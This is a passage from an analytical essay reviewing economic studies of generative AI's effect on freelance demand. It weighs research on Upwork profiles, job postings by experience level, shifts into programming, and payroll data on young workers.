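For each quarter, they fit a model that uses these parts to predict how many contracts a freelancer wins, measured as log(1 + contracts). They then calculate how much each part raises or lowers the prediction. Because the parts overlap, they use Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added to the model. Suppose a profile had only two parts, reputation and credentials. If reputation raises the prediction by 0.3 on its own but by 0.1 after credentials are added, its Shapley value is the average, 0.2.

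The strength of a profile is the average of three of these values over the quarters before ChatGPT:

strength = (self-presentation + credentials + reputation) / 3

A profile therefore counts as strong if it resembles the profiles of people who won a lot of work. This resemblance is related to the quality of someone's work but does not measure it directly.

Siddiq and Zhang split freelancers into a top and a bottom half by profile strength and test whether the top half's lead in contracts shrank more in occupations more exposed to AI. Their exposure score is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could help someone do in half the time or less. Translation scores highest and audio production scores zero. Graphic design also scores zero, because the score doesn't count image generators, so they can check Hui's results for ChatGPT but not for image work.

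They make the same comparison between the more expensive half of freelancers and the cheaper half. The table shows how each lead changed in the most exposed occupations, relative to occupations with no exposure.

| Lead in contracts | Whole period after ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong profiles over weak ones | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Expensive freelancers over cheap ones | −3.2% (not significant) | −7.9% |

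Both leads shrank, most sharply in the final year. If clients had responded to AI-written cover letters by relying more on freelancers' records, the lead of strong profiles should have grown.

The 7.9% is a change in the gap in contracts between cheaper and more expensive freelancers. UCLA Anderson Review, published by the authors' business school, instead describes it as an increase in the contracts won by cheaper freelancers. But contracts in the most exposed occupations fell by 9.6% over the same year, relative to unexposed ones, so cheaper freelancers may simply have lost less work than more expensive ones.

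The result for strong profiles shares two weaknesses with Hui's study. One is that the scale makes the same percentage loss look larger for busier freelancers. If everyone lost 10% of their contracts, the change would be −0.083 for a freelancer who wins four contracts a quarter and −0.035 for one who wins one contract every two quarters. Strong profiles mostly belonged to busy freelancers (the correlation between profile strength and earlier demand was 0.71), so equal percentage losses could produce much of the 6.2%.

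The other weakness is that the data come from a single snapshot of surviving profiles, so weaker freelancers who quit are missing. Siddiq and Zhang took the snapshot more than three years after ChatGPT's release, which gave people more time to quit. They found 201,857 searchable profiles, while Hui and colleagues found 568,647 in April 2023, although the two teams may have searched differently.

The comparison by price is less vulnerable to the problem of scale. Expensive freelancers won more work than cheap ones before ChatGPT, but they were only slightly more likely to have strong profiles (a correlation of 0.07). The hourly rates date from March 2026, but they correlate strongly (0.85) with what the same freelancers earned per hour before ChatGPT.

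Chance is a more serious concern for both results. Everyone in a job category has the same exposure score, so the study effectively compares 102 categories, not 49,610 independent people. Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the scores among the categories 2,000 times to see how often chance would produce effects as large as those they found. For strong profiles, 35% of the shuffles produced effects that large over the whole period and 17% did in the final year. For price, the figures were 41% and 12%.

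Both effects appeared together in far fewer shuffles, at 4.4% and 0.5%. Those figures overstate the evidence, because two unrelated results that each occur by chance one time in five will occur together only one time in 25. The final year still provides fairly good evidence that clients' choices shifted, but the evidence for the whole period is weak.

Siddiq and Zhang's main result is that the combined importance of the three parts other than price fell by 7.8% in the most exposed occupations, while the importance of price rose by 1.1%. This is weaker evidence about quality than it seems, because the text of a profile also identifies a person's occupation. When clients hire fewer translators, the word "translator" in a profile predicts fewer contracts. The measured importance of the text then falls among translators, even if clients still prefer good translators as much as before. The comparison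 of strong and weak profiles is a better test of whether quality still matters to clients.

### Job postings for novices and veterans

Counting job postings avoids both of these weaknesses, since a posting exists whether or not a freelancer later closes an account. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, analyzed more than 3 million postings from 2021 to September 2023 on a large freelancing platform that wished to remain anonymous. They sorted the postings into 116 kinds of work by the skills that clients asked for. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and their own judgment to place each kind in one of three groups:

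- Substitutable work: a non-expert can do it about equally well with AI alone. This group has 12 kinds of work, mostly writing and translation.
- Complementary work: AI at least halves the time an expert needs, but a non-expert still cannot do it well. This group has 59 kinds, including much programming.
- Unaffected work: AI gives only limited help. This group has 45 kinds and serves as the comparison.

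Clients on this platform also state whether they want a cheap novice, an intermediate freelancer or a more expensive veteran. The table shows how postings changed after ChatGPT's release, relative to unaffected work. Each cell gives the estimate in logarithms, its standard error in parentheses and the equivalent percentage. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Experience requested | Substitutable work | Complementary work |
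|---|---|---|
| Novice | −0.19 (0.08), −17%* | −0.16 (0.07), −15%* |
| Intermediate | −0.28 (0.09), −24%* | −0.03 (0.05), −3% |
| Veteran | −0.30 (0.10), −26%* | −0.04 (0.05), −4% |

In work that AI could substitute for, demand fell at every level of experience, among clients willing to pay more for a veteran as well as those who wanted someone cheap. These declines are true percentage changes, and they support the claim that quality gave no protection.

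The table gives little support to the claim that the best freelancers were hurt more than others. The estimated fall is largest for veterans, but the differences between the three levels are small compared with their standard errors, and Teutloff and colleagues describe the effect as roughly similar across them. The publicity made a stronger claim, as it did for Hui's paper. Complexity Science Hub, a research institute to which one of the co-authors belongs, wrote in its press release *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?* that in substitutable work "the largest reduction in demand was for experienced workers."

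In complementary work, only the fall for novices is statistically significant. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that companies' junior staff can now use AI to do work that once went to cheap freelancers. Experience may therefore protect people whose work still needs an expert, but the standard errors are large, so part of the gap between novices and the rest could be chance.

These figures describe what clients asked for, not the record of the person they hired. A novice can win a job meant for an experienced freelancer, so the study cannot show whether a Top Rated writer lost more work than an ordinary one.

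### Strong freelancers who change their work

Freelancers can also respond to AI by moving to different work, and there is some evidence that stronger freelancers do this more. Lysyakov and Viswanathan (2023), in *Threatened by AI*, studied a platform where designers compete in contests for clients' projects. Before ChatGPT existed, the platform introduced an AI system that made simple logos. Some designers who had mostly entered simple logo contests then left the platform. Designers who had already entered more complex contests shifted further toward that work.

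Successful designers also submitted more entries to each contest and made their designs more complex and emotional. Unsuccessful designers entered more contests without changing the quality of their designs. Maryland Smith Research (2022) reported in a summary of the study that less experienced designers were more likely to leave.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI hurt the best freelancers most. Hui's data would also miss this kind of exit. But the study measured which contests people entered and what they submitted, not how much the stronger designers earned after moving. The AI system could also make only simple logos, so designers could turn to complex contests instead. ChatGPT can attempt almost any kind of writing, so a good copyeditor may have fewer other kinds of work to turn to.

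Programming was one possible destination. In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), Liu, Xu and colleagues followed 132,260 freelancers who bid for jobs on a large platform both before and after ChatGPT's release. For each job, they calculated the share of the required skills that involved programming. They then compared freelancers who had mostly bid for work exposed to ChatGPT with those who had not:

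- Among freelancers with a perfect rating of 5, the programming share rose by 7.0 percentage points more for the exposed group. Among all others, it rose by 1.4 points more.
- Among freelancers who had earned money on the platform before ChatGPT, it rose by 10.8 points more. Among those who had earned nothing, it fell slightly.

Liu and his co-authors conclude that highly skilled freelancers account for most of the movement into programming. But their low-skilled group includes everyone without a perfect rating, and about 75% of freelancers had no reviews at all, so the group consists largely of people whose quality was unrecorded.

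The study also shows where freelancers bid, which is different from where they won work. Demand for exposed programming work fell about as much as demand for other exposed work, and bids per job rose more. Exposed freelancers who moved into programming still earned about 12% more per bid and avoided a loss in total earnings, while those who stayed in exposed work lost about 21%. Some of that difference may be because the freelancers who moved were already more capable or determined.

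Moves like these could make good writers appear to have fared worse in Hui's results than they did. Hui and colleagues collected the freelancers' profiles in April 2023, so a writer who had relisted as a programmer by then would not be counted among the writers. The effect is probably small, because people had only five months to switch.

### High-value contracts and commodified tasks

Upwork has published a more optimistic account. Its *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* (2025) reported that AI was mainly replacing the lowest-value and most routine jobs. Freelancers whose jobs involved a substantial amount of coding earned 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022, and those who did AI-related work charged over 40% more per hour than those who did not. Kelly Monahan, who runs Upwork's research institute, said in Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study*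 that the people who earned more from AI work typically already had experience in their field. Stephany's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (2026) says that Upwork has also reported growth in contracts worth more than $1,000.

Upwork makes its money when clients hire freelancers, so it has an interest in showing that clients still need them. A contract's value does not measure the quality of the freelancer who wins it. An excellent copyeditor may live on $50 jobs and would not benefit from growth in large contracts, while a beginner may win a $2,000 contract to build a website. Inflation may also explain part of the 11% rise in coding pay over more than two years.

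A newer comparison by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork also does not separate stronger from weaker freelancers. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) found that clients posted budgets about 52% higher for fixed-price jobs related to AI than for other jobs in the same line of work and month. These are the budgets clients announced, not the sums they paid.

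The report suggests that the decline in writing work continued after Hui's data end. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, content-writing jobs on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as job postings overall. Chin and colleagues think clients may now use ChatGPT to draft the blog posts and product descriptions they once paid for.

Fabian Stephany, who studies AI and work at the University of Oxford, argues that AI threatens commodified tasks more than freelancers as such. He means narrow, repetitive tasks that a client can easily describe and compare, such as summarizing a report. A legal translator's work is more complex because it also requires legal knowledge and a sense of what could go wrong if a phrase is inaccurate.

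Teutloff and colleagues' results partly support the view that the task matters more than the person doing it. Postings for "About Us" pages fell by 59% relative to unaffected work, while those for fiction writing and editing did not fall significantly. If this view is right, a good record should offer little protection to freelancers whose tasks AI can do, which fits Hui's finding.

Stephany's argument does not explain why the best freelancers would lose the most, because if they do more of the complex work, they should lose less. Yet in Hui's data, writers whose past jobs were mostly expert-level did not lose less than others. Clients may have marked jobs as expert-level because they wanted very good writing, even when the task was simple enough for ChatGPT.

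### Young employees and experienced ones

In ordinary employment, beginners seem to have lost the most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined records from ADP, a large American payroll company, through June 2026. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups, ranked by exposure to AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

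Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen present these results as descriptive facts and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Some of the differences between exposed and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT's release. The gap also shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

Even if AI caused the gap, the gap would not contradict the results from Upwork, because age in a company is different from reputation on a platform. A 24-year-old can have a Top Rated badge on Upwork. The gap in the payroll data also comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Most experienced employees already have a job, so a slowdown in hiring affects them less. Freelancers must keep winning new contracts, so even those with excellent records suffer when clients stop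 hiring.

Experienced employees may also have knowledge that AI lacks. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest that AI can replace codified knowledge, such as that in textbooks, more easily than the tacit knowledge people gain through practice. A senior employee may know which customers need special care and why an earlier project failed. A freelancer with a badge has pleased past clients, but one hired to correct a single document has little chance to learn about the client's business.

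Freelancers on longer projects have more opportunity to gain such knowledge, and demand for them seems to have fallen less. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, postings for substitutable jobs lasting up to three weeks fell by 25%. The estimated falls for longer jobs were between 6% and 13%, and none was statistically significant.
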